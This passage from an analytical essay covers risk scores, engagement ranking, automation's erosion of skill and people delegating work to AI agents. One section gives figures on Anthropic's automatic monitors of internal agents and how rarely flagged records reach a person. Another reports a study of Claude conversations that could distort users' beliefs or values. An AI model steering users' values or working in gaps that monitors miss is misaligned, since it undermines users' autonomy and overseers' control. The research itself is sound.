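In 2011 Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, examined the results in more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Before her study, there was "virtually no evidence" of how such tools affected imprisonment, crime or racial disparities in practice. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

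Judges at first became more lenient, but the law had also changed, and they now had to give a reason if they required money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. They may have released more people because the rule made refusal more trouble, without changing how they weighed risk against liberty. Their later return to old habits suggests that most had not permanently changed how they weighed the two.

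The judges also had reasons to be cautious regardless of the score. Kentucky elects its trial judges, as the American Constitution Society (2018) notes in its summary of a report by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac. Voters may blame a judge if a released defendant commits a serious crime, but few will hear about someone who stayed in jail unnecessarily.

The direction of the effect also varies by place. An opinion article in The Hill contrasts New Jersey, where risk scores contributed to a sharp fall in pretrial detention, with Lucas County, Ohio, where detention rose after the court adopted them. If scores by themselves made officials more averse to risk, the results would probably be more consistent.

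Judges can also use a score without being influenced by it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American courts, reports that they cited scores selectively to justify harsher conditions. They were trying to get through heavy caseloads, follow the law and withstand public scrutiny. If a judge cites a high score to support a decision she would have made anyway, the score gives her a new argument without changing her goal.

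The field studies do not clearly confirm Green and Chen's finding. There was little overall change in Wisconsin, and the change in Kentucky was in the opposite direction and partly temporary.

### Overriding the score at a child-welfare hotline

Evidence from a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is closer to the laboratory result. Hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on administrative records about the family. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

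Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared 12,680 reports from before the change with 10,946 from after it. Staff investigated 63% of reports before and 57% after. The rate rose from 65% to 77% for the highest-risk cases but fell from 61% to 49% for all others. Investigations also led to services for the family more often, in 17% of cases after the change compared with 14% before.

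Decisions had come to follow estimated risk more closely, as they did in Green and Chen's experiment. Fogliato and colleagues mention a shift in the staff's criteria as one possible explanation. But the county had changed a rule at the same time, and most of the effect appeared where that rule applied. In the statistical model, the odds of an investigation roughly tripled for the highest-risk cases relative to the rest, while each extra point on the score affected the odds about as much as before. Investigations of other cases fell, perhaps because staff were looking into more high-risk cases and had less time for the rest.

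A software fault provides some evidence of how staff made decisions when the rule did not apply. The system miscalculated some scores, so certain high-risk cases appeared without the requirement for a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated these about as often as the cases that did carry the requirement. They could still see the family's records, and may have begun to pay more attention to the kinds of history the score was based on. That could be reweighting, or they may have learned which facts predict harm. However, the fault did not affect cases at random. The affected cases may have been more serious in ways that staff could hear on the telephone, and most still had fairly high scores.

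Staff did not always follow the software. Both before and after the change, their investigation rate was 9 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for other reports. If the county had investigated the highest-scoring cases automatically, the gap would have been 15 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes another study of the same hotline, in which staff thought the tool was unreliable and made a shared game of working out how it behaved.

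### Prescribing habits that outlasted the software

None of these studies shows what happens once the software is gone. Li and Zhou (2025) had an unusual opportunity to study this in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. From July 2016 until spring 2019, the medical-records company Practice Fusion secretly included alerts in its software to promote Purdue Pharma's long-acting opioids. The alerts looked to doctors like impartial advice about pain.

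Li and Zhou compared doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software in 2011 with doctors in the same federal incentive programme who used other software. The two groups had similar trends before the alerts began. While the alerts were active, the Practice Fusion doctors made 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than the other group. From 2019 to 2021, after the company had removed the alerts, they still made 11.6% more. Addicted patients who kept asking for the drugs do not seem to explain this, because the number of patients rose but the supply per patient did not, and the effect was similar among doctors who had moved and so had new patients.

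Li and Zhou describe the lasting effect as a change in beliefs and habits. If the doctors had come to think that more patients needed opioids, they were pursuing the same goal with worse information. The lasting effect was significantly smaller in states where public attention to Practice Fusion's 2020 legal settlement was greater, which supports this interpretation. Doctors apparently corrected for the advice once they learned that someone had paid for it. They would have had no reason to do so if they had come to care less about addiction.

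So a machine can change how professionals act for years without necessarily changing what they want. Kentucky's judges, who could see the score and dispute it, went back to their earlier habits, while the doctors did not know there was anything to dispute.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the goal of the teams that designed the News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

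Facebook's ranking software needed a numerical score for each post. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021, from internal documents, that a post earned one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. An angry argument in the comments could therefore earn a post as many points as a friendly conversation.

Publishers and political parties noticed the effects of Facebook's new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a divisive article about things white people say had done extremely well while articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to go from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties that had made this shift also worried about its effect on democracy, which suggests they were responding to a reward rather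 than adopting a new value.

In a 2022 article, Kevin Reuning, Anne Whitesell and Lee Hannah compared the Facebook pages of local American parties. They found that engagement with Republican posts rose relative to Democratic ones after Facebook changed its algorithm. As independent researchers outside the company, they could not see how it ranked the posts, so they wrote only that the algorithm "may have" caused this.

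Facebook's own staff proposed corrections, including an end to favouring posts likely to pass through long chains of resharing. Facebook did this for political and health content in spring 2020. But according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of meaningful interactions. The *Washington Post* reported that Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry emoji, eventually to zero. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

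Zuckerberg's reported answer looks like replacement, because he judged a correction to the measure by its effect on that measure. Another possibility is that the company's leaders wanted activity from the start and described it in more attractive terms. Comments and reshares had been falling in 2017, and the company had commercial reasons to want them back. The leaders later changed the weights, which is evidence that they had not lost sight of the public purpose altogether.

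### Law schools without a machine

Measurement can have similar effects without software to pursue the target. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the rankings published by *U.S. News & World Report*. They reported their findings in "Rankings and Reactivity" (2007) and, after more than 200 interviews, in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). The magazine combined reputation surveys, entrance-test scores, graduates' employment and other figures into a single number, and people at each school decided how to respond.

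Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some admitted students with weaker scores to part-time courses that the ranking did not count, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Many administrators disliked the rankings but felt they could not ignore them, because applicants, employers and university presidents took them into account.

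This is much like the response to Facebook's new ranking, so measurement and competition are enough to produce it without software. Software may still add to the effect, because a publisher on Facebook could see within hours which posts had spread, while a law school saw its position once a year. Faster feedback probably makes people adapt sooner, though neither case measures this.

The law schools also show that a goal can survive for decades under a bad measure. In November 2022, after more than thirty years of rankings, Yale's law school stopped cooperating with the magazine. Its dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and low-income students. Harvard and others followed, and the magazine changed the weights in its formula. Yale had always ranked first and risked less than most by leaving, so its decision is weak evidence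 about schools whose staff had built their careers on climbing the list.

### Incentives, law, management and software

In most of these cases, the organisation changed several things at once. Kentucky introduced a score and a legal presumption, Allegheny County introduced a score and a supervisor's approval, and Facebook changed its ranking while it was trying to reverse a fall in activity. A comparison of before and after therefore measures their combined effect. Even a comparison with other places, such as New Jersey and Ohio, mixes differences in software with differences in law and politics.

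The Wisconsin trial avoids this problem, because the law and the court were the same whether or not the judge saw the PSA. A court would have to repeat Green and Chen's design with judges to separate their estimates of risk from the weight they give those estimates.

The organisations also rarely wrote down how they weighed their aims before the software arrived. CarCorp is the exception, because a researcher was there while the staff were still arguing about what counted as a good lead.

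### Objectives in plain language

All of these systems scored or ranked people, patients or posts. An AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language could make the early stages of a project like CarCorp's much shorter. Anthropic tested such an agent in spring 2025, when it let its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The agent gave staff discounts when they asked, sold some goods below cost and lost money. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's published account, describes an agent that pursued a clear objective badly. However, Anthropic did not measure whether anyone's goals changed, and its staff did not depend on the shop.

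Setting a target for the software was slow at CarCorp, but it taught the staff that they disagreed about quality, that dealers did not share their decisions and that a threshold would exclude people. A manager who told an agent to "improve the quality of our leads" could skip those arguments, and the staff might never learn what they disagreed about.

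## Studies of people who supervise automation or work through AI agents

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that when a machine takes over routine control, as in chemical plants and aircraft, the people who supervise it lose the practice that taught them how the process behaves. If this also happens to people who supervise AI agents, they might become worse at choosing goals as well as at carrying them out.

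### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls. Experienced operators can change a setting with few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched for years may become a beginner again. The operator then has to act when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control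 room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Some managers made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

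Even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions, because it makes them faster than he can and takes more into account. Companies often buy the computer for those reasons. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the decisions are "acceptable" in general. In the terms used here, he is comparing the results with a goal, because he can no longer follow how the machine reached them.

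### Pilots and doctors who use automation

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of Bainbridge's argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots used. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Those who thought about other things while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

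Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade, so the result supports only half of her argument, and 16 pilots are a small sample. But the skills that declined are closer to setting a goal.

In a larger study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

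### From skill at the controls to skill at choosing goals

In both studies, somebody else had set the goal. A pilot who loses track of his position still wants to land at the right airport, and a doctor who misses adenomas still wants to find them. Losing skill makes them worse at reaching the goal but doesn't change it.

The argument extends to goals only if people learn what is worth wanting from the same practice that teaches them how to get it. Bainbridge offers some support for this. She held that operators develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it works, and that they draw on it to invent strategies for unusual situations. A librarian who has handled requests for years might know that people keep asking about a mill that closed in 1974, and suggest that the library collect its records. A librarian who has only approved the software's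 orders might have the same values but never think of this, so she would have fewer aims to choose from.

No study of pilots or plant operators appears to have measured this. A library service could test it by having some new librarians choose books for two years while others supervise software that does so. Both groups would then write a buying policy for an unfamiliar town, and researchers would count the kinds of reader and the trade-offs that each policy mentions. They would also need to ask the town's readers which policy they preferred, because a policy that lists more aims is not necessarily better.

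Any effect could take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" skills that former manual operators had and later operators would lack. Most people who direct AI agents today likewise learned their trade before agents could do it. Even if they set goals well, that would be weak evidence of how well their successors will.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

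AI companies are a good place to look for a shift from doing work to choosing what work gets done, because their staff make heavy use of some of the most capable agents. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

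By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June they had run for less time than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of work done, since an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds to the total. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) describes a few users who seem comfortable with many agents at once and a majority who use them sparingly and hesitantly.

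OpenAI also found that in the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI's figure combines two kinds of intervention. A researcher who writes "you're reading the wrong log file" is correcting the machine. One who writes "compare it with the smaller model instead" may have looked at the first results and changed her mind about what she wanted to know, as Dewey would have expected. If most interventions were of the second kind, researchers would still be revising their goals during the work, and an agent that needed no help might deprive them of the chance to do so.

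OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This fits the company's statement that people set the priorities. But OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, and a plan takes far fewer of them than a program. A researcher could accept an agent's half-page suggestion for her next three months of work, and it would add little to the count.

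### What Anthropic means by "leads"

OpenAI drew its categories from a list of more than sixty research tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, divided the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It also proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated each task. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, redirects it when needed and approves the result. At level 5, AI works with little or no human involvement.

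Anthropic applied this scale to its own research and development in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None had reached level 5, at which an AI system would also identify the problem and decide what needed doing.

These figures come from the company's own reading of its Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work carries risk. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its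 internal data, which could eventually provide a check on the figures.

A person who gives Claude a high-level request has chosen a goal, at least in outline. But the 26% figure doesn't measure how much choosing people do, because deciding what to work on is one of the categories on Epoch AI's list. If a manager asks Claude which of nine experiments to continue, reads its recommendation and approves it, Claude could count as leading that task too. The manager would keep the authority to choose, but Claude would have compared the options. Lindblom thought officials work out how much one aim is worth in terms of another while making such comparisons.

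Some evidence suggests that models are improving at choices of this kind. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that people and models chose in research sessions. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. A next step usually serves a question that somebody has already asked, so the result concerns tactics more than priorities. A judge who cared about a different question might also have ranked the steps differently.

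Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an engineer's career as a progression from carrying out tasks to choosing goals. A new engineer receives a specific task, such as fixing an export button. Later she receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and designs the approach herself. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. If Claude fixes the buttons and investigates the networks, new engineers will have fewer opportunities to learn how to choose goals, which is a version of the problem Bainbridge raised about later generations.

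### The work of checking

When people delegate more work, they have more to check. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

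People also cannot watch most of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person each week.

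The second system flags one or two records per thousand, so people see about one in every one to two million through this route. This isn't the only human check, because staff also look at what their own agents produce. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" for rare events that somebody has to notice quickly, and Anthropic has built something similar. Her question about who would notice a faulty alarm applies here too. The monitors are built to catch dangerous behaviour, so they would probably not flag an agent that worked safely and competently on a question nobody much wanted answered.

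Staff may misjudge how much they gain from agents once the time spent on this checking is counted. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, described by gentic.news, the median estimate was that a recent Claude model had raised their output about fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 trial, for example, METR had 16 experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using them. Tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown may have disappeared, but people could still misjudge how they spend their time.

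### Value judgements in ordinary conversations

Most people who use AI are not managing research agents. Anthropic sorted Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 by the form of the exchange. In 52%, people worked with the model, for example to learn something or improve a draft, and in 45% they mainly handed it a task to complete. These categories don't measure whether people decide for themselves what they want. Someone who asks for a finished cover letter may know exactly what she wants, while someone who talks with the model for an hour may be asking it what to do with her life.

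Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined the second kind of case in *Who's in Charge?* They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. For example, the model might tell someone that their partner had behaved wrongly, or write a difficult message that the person then appeared to send word for word.

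Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and those involving value judgements in about one in 2,100. Milder cases were much more common, and rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations had become more common over time and users rated them more favourably than others.

A low rate can still mean many cases when millions of people use a system every day. But the study measured the potential for harm, and a transcript rarely shows what a person believed beforehand or did later. Someone who asks whether her sister was selfish may already have made up her mind and want someone else to agree, or she may ask three friends the same question that evening. To find out whether the model changed what she valued, researchers would have to ask her view before the conversation and again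 some weeks later.

People may like an influence that changes what they want, as in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation. But they might like these conversations simply because a clear answer is a relief.

### What people say they want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each participant considered one randomly chosen task from each area, such as booking travel or getting support in emotional distress. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

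| Area | Average, 0–4 | None | The entire amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Communication came second to travel, with an average of 2.37, and 25.3% of answers about it were for complete automation. Its tasks included translation and appointment scheduling, which leave little to decide about the message. That may explain the result, which is a little surprising because what to tell a friend seems as personal as what to do with one's savings.

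Trust in the AI agent was by far the best predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more desired automation, after the researchers allowed for other differences. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, but this effect was much smaller, at 0.08 points per point of worry. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of that task. They may have learned that it worked, come to care less about doing the task, or been keener to delegate from the start, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

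Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final word. One participant wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to ask before confirming it. In the written answers, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, including 25.6% that asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override. People may have taken that right for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task. Still, the answers are better evidence that people want to take part than that they want final authority.

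The survey had no question about who should choose the goal. Every participant first read a definition of an AI agent as a program that takes actions "to achieve user-defined goals", so they had reason to assume that they would still choose the goals themselves. They were also unusually favourable to AI, with 62% having a positive attitude to it, and they were mostly judging arrangements they had only imagined.

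### What people do when they can delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the colours, and trades could leave everyone better off. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. On every turn, players could also choose to act without the AI.

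| Kind of help | Would choose it for another game | Offers made with it | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | 54.9% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15.2% | 43.4% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 48.5% | +0.084 |

(The remaining 21.4% would have chosen no AI. The last column compares each group's gains, as a share of the highest possible, with an average of 0.537 in an earlier experiment without AI.)

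More than twice as many people said they would choose the advisor as said they would choose the delegate. But when the delegate was the only help available, players used it for nearly half of their offers, not much less often than they used the advisor. They preferred to keep control, but many gave it up when they would otherwise have had to work out an offer alone in 60 seconds. Köbis and colleagues found a similar gap between how often people delegated and what they said they preferred.

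The benefit of delegating is less certain than the preference for control. The gain of 0.084 was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The researchers attribute the gain to removing a "human filter", because players with an advisor or a coach often edited or ignored good advice. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and about half of these changes made the trade smaller. Players with a coach kept their first answer to someone else's offer 96% of the time.

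But players made about as many successful offers with the AI advisor as with the AI delegate, and those offers were about as good. The larger difference was in the offers players made without AI, which were better in the delegate games. The researchers say stronger bargainers may have chosen to play those games by hand, so human editing may not explain the gap.

The experimenters also assumed that players wanted what they were paid for. Many people favoured small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, and earned less than they could have. If they misjudged what their chips were worth, the AI was helping them towards their own goal. If they also cared about treating the others fairly, the AI's objective left out part of what they wanted, and the higher gains partly reflect that omission. Because the experimenters assigned the values of the chips, the results can't show whether handing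 over the bargaining changed what anyone wanted.

### From doing to choosing

Optimists about AI agents often expect people to move up from doing tasks to choosing them. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic hand over a great deal of work to agents, but neither company has published a breakdown of how those researchers spend the time they save, so there is less evidence that they spend it choosing tasks.

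That breakdown could differ greatly between two people whose agents do equally well. A researcher with a 40-hour week might spend 4 hours choosing questions, 30 writing and running programs, and 6 checking results. Suppose agents take over 24 hours of the programming. If she spends all of that time checking their work, she will spend 30 hours a week checking and still only 4 choosing questions. If she splits it evenly between checking and choosing, she will spend 18 hours checking and 16 choosing. An index like Anthropic's could give the same score in both cases.

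The companies' reports look more like the first case. Review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and long tasks at OpenAI usually need a person to step in. These are signs that people are steering and checking, though they may also be spending more time deciding what to pursue.

Some people may not want to move from doing the work to supervising it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it. Monitoring was boring but carried responsibility, and it gave operators no chance to maintain the abilities they would need in an emergency. The operators still cared about the plant, but they wanted to run it themselves, which the goal of "more output for less effort" didn't include.

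People take on new work when they gain new capacity. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This work included nice-to-have tools and experiments that had not previously been worth anyone's time. Some of these projects must have been on people's lists for years, while the rest may have occurred to them only because an agent could do the work with little human effort.

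OpenAI reported a similar case. On 7 August 2026, it restricted where its researchers could run its most capable model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to training and experiments with that class of model fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI says some researchers found other uses for computing power they could no longer use as planned. They may have been choosing among their own goals by turning to experiments they already wanted to run. But if they looked for something to run because the machines were free, their goal came from the means available, much as Winner thought had happened at NASA after the Moon landings.

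## What people do when machines can do the necessary work

People who work through AI agents still have necessary work, because somebody has to check and correct what the agents produce. Several writers have imagined a world in which machines do all the necessary work and people can spend their days as they like. They disagree about whether people would still have goals worth pursuing and, if so, which ones.

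### Keynes and Arendt on freedom from work

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that within a hundred years, people in the richer countries would live four to eight times as well as in his day. If they avoided major wars and a large rise in population, he expected them to have solved, or nearly solved, the economic problem, by which he meant the struggle for subsistence. He thought people could fully satisfy needs such as food and warmth, though perhaps not the wish to be better off than their neighbours.

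Keynes expected people to find freedom from necessary work hard to live with. He thought evolution had shaped human instincts for making a living, so people would lose their "traditional purpose". As evidence, he pointed to the rich, most of whom he thought had used their freedom badly, and to well-off wives who no longer had to cook and clean but could find nothing more amusing to do. He quoted an old charwoman's epitaph for herself, which looks forward to doing nothing for ever while others sing, and remarked that life would be tolerable only for those who did the singing. He expected most people to want some work for ages to come, and suggested sharing out what was left in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

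Keynes also expected people's goals to change, but in the opposite direction to the one Winner described. People had come to love money as a possession and not only as a means to enjoy life, which is a case of replacement. Society tolerated this because it helped build capital. When there was enough capital, he thought, people would "once more value ends above means".

The fifteen-hour week has not arrived. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, published by Project Syndicate, notes that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since then. Another possible reason is that people keep finding new things to want, including things their neighbours have, so they can still have reasons to work after their country has become several times richer.

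In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished labour, work and action. Labour is what people must do over and over to stay alive, such as growing food and cleaning. Work produces lasting things, such as tables and poems. Action is what people do and say among others, above all in politics, where they can start something new. Arendt thought modern society had come to treat almost every activity as labour, a way of earning a living. She worried that automation would free people from labour when they no longer knew the activities that made this freedom worth having.

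Keynes thought people would struggle with free time mostly because they were used to working, and that practice might help. But practice would not help the labourers Arendt describes if they could think of nothing to do except labour. A library board that no longer has to buy books could spend its meetings talking to readers, but only if its members remember that the library has other purposes.

### Suits on games

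The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people who had everything they needed would play games. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). In his longer definition, a player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. Suits called this the prelusory goal. The rules forbid more efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying a golf ball to the hole, and the player accepts them because they make the game possible.

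A machine cannot win a golfer's game for her by putting the ball in the hole. In Suits's Utopia, machines supply whatever anyone asks for, but a carpenter may still want to build a house. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* explains that, because robots could build it at once, a carpenter who insists on hammering in every nail is like a basketball player dribbling the ball down the court. He is playing a game, whatever he calls it. Suits thought that even art would disappear, because it depends on hopes, griefs and moral dilemmas that Utopians would not have.

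The argument about art holds only in a world without disappointed love or bereavement, which machines would not create just by doing all the work. *Utopia and the meaning of life* treats Suits's Utopia more as a way to argue that people should look for challenges to overcome for their own sake than as a forecast.

Suits also counted many activities as games. But a woman who knits her grandson a jumper when a shop sells better ones may not care about the challenge. She wants him to have something she made.

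### Goals that include one's own doing

Some goals concern only a result, such as a clean shirt or a cure for malaria. Others include who brings the result about. The theory of expected utility can represent both, because an outcome can include who did the work. Let y stand for the jumper, and let h be 1 if the grandmother knits it and 0 if a machine does. If

u(y, 1) = u(y, 0),

she can delegate the knitting and lose nothing. If u(y, 1) is larger, a machine that makes an identical jumper gives her less than she wanted. A much better jumper might make up for that. But for someone whose goal is to swim the English Channel, h = 0 is worth nothing, however good the boat.

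One way to tell these goals apart is to offer the person the result. When a friend hands an angler a fish, whether he goes home happy or keeps fishing shows whether the fish was all he wanted. If the grandmother asks a machine for a blue jumper to fit a boy of six, she has mistranslated her goal, which was to make the jumper herself. If she buys jumpers for ten years and comes to think that only the jumper matters, she has reweighted her goal.

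Other people's wishes can give someone a goal that a machine cannot meet for them. A boy may want a jumper from his grandmother, and a man whose friend has insulted him wants an apology from that friend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers such cases in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he asks which purposes would survive if technology could do everything better. Exercise would lose its usual point if a pill could keep people fit, but people could still set themselves or each other goals that require their own effort. They could also keep up traditions and promises that a machine cannot honour for them.

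In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomed the end of most jobs but worried that machines would also take away opportunities for achievement. Many people want to make a difference to the world, for example by helping to cure a disease. If machines find the cures, people will benefit from them without having had any part in producing them. Danaher's preferred answer, which is close to Suits's, is for people to develop skills and pursue achievements in games and other activities with little at stake outside them.

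Activities such as knitting and golf would survive best for a moral reason, which is that doing them badly harms nobody. A doctor who wants her patients to recover can hand that goal to a better machine, and she probably should. If she also wants to heal them herself, acting on that wish would put them at risk. So even if people still want to do important things themselves, they may have to let machines do them when the result matters a great deal to somebody else.

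### Whether chosen difficulty can replace need

People already do many things that machines do better. Computers have been stronger than the best human chess players for decades, and millions of people still play. Hunting, sewing and growing vegetables were once necessities and are now hobbies, though far fewer people do them. But most people with hobbies are also needed at work or by their families, so their enjoyment is weak evidence that hobbies could fill a whole life.

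Necessary work gives people a reason to keep going and the knowledge that they are helping someone, which a chosen difficulty may not. A farmer gets up to milk her cows even when she would rather stay in bed, because they will suffer if she doesn't, and she knows that somebody will drink the milk. A chess player can stop when the game bores her. Suits saw this problem. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper imagines Utopians who decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living, and persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones.

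People may not need to deceive themselves in this way if they can come to need each other. A choir with only two altos needs both of them at the concert. A loudspeaker could play the missing part, but the members want to sing the piece themselves, so an alto who stays home lets the others down. This need comes from their choice, but it can still motivate her to go to rehearsal on a wet evening, much as a job would.

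It is still weaker than economic need, since nobody goes hungry if the choir breaks up. It may also leave some people out, because a choir can turn away someone nobody likes, while an employer who is short of staff will hire him.

These arguments could be tested more directly. Existing studies follow people who lost their work, came into money or retired. Researchers could instead give two groups of volunteers similar vegetable plots, tell one group truthfully that a food bank relies on its harvest, and tell the other that its vegetables are surplus. They could then compare how many people in each group are still weeding in the second year.

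### Unemployment in Marienthal

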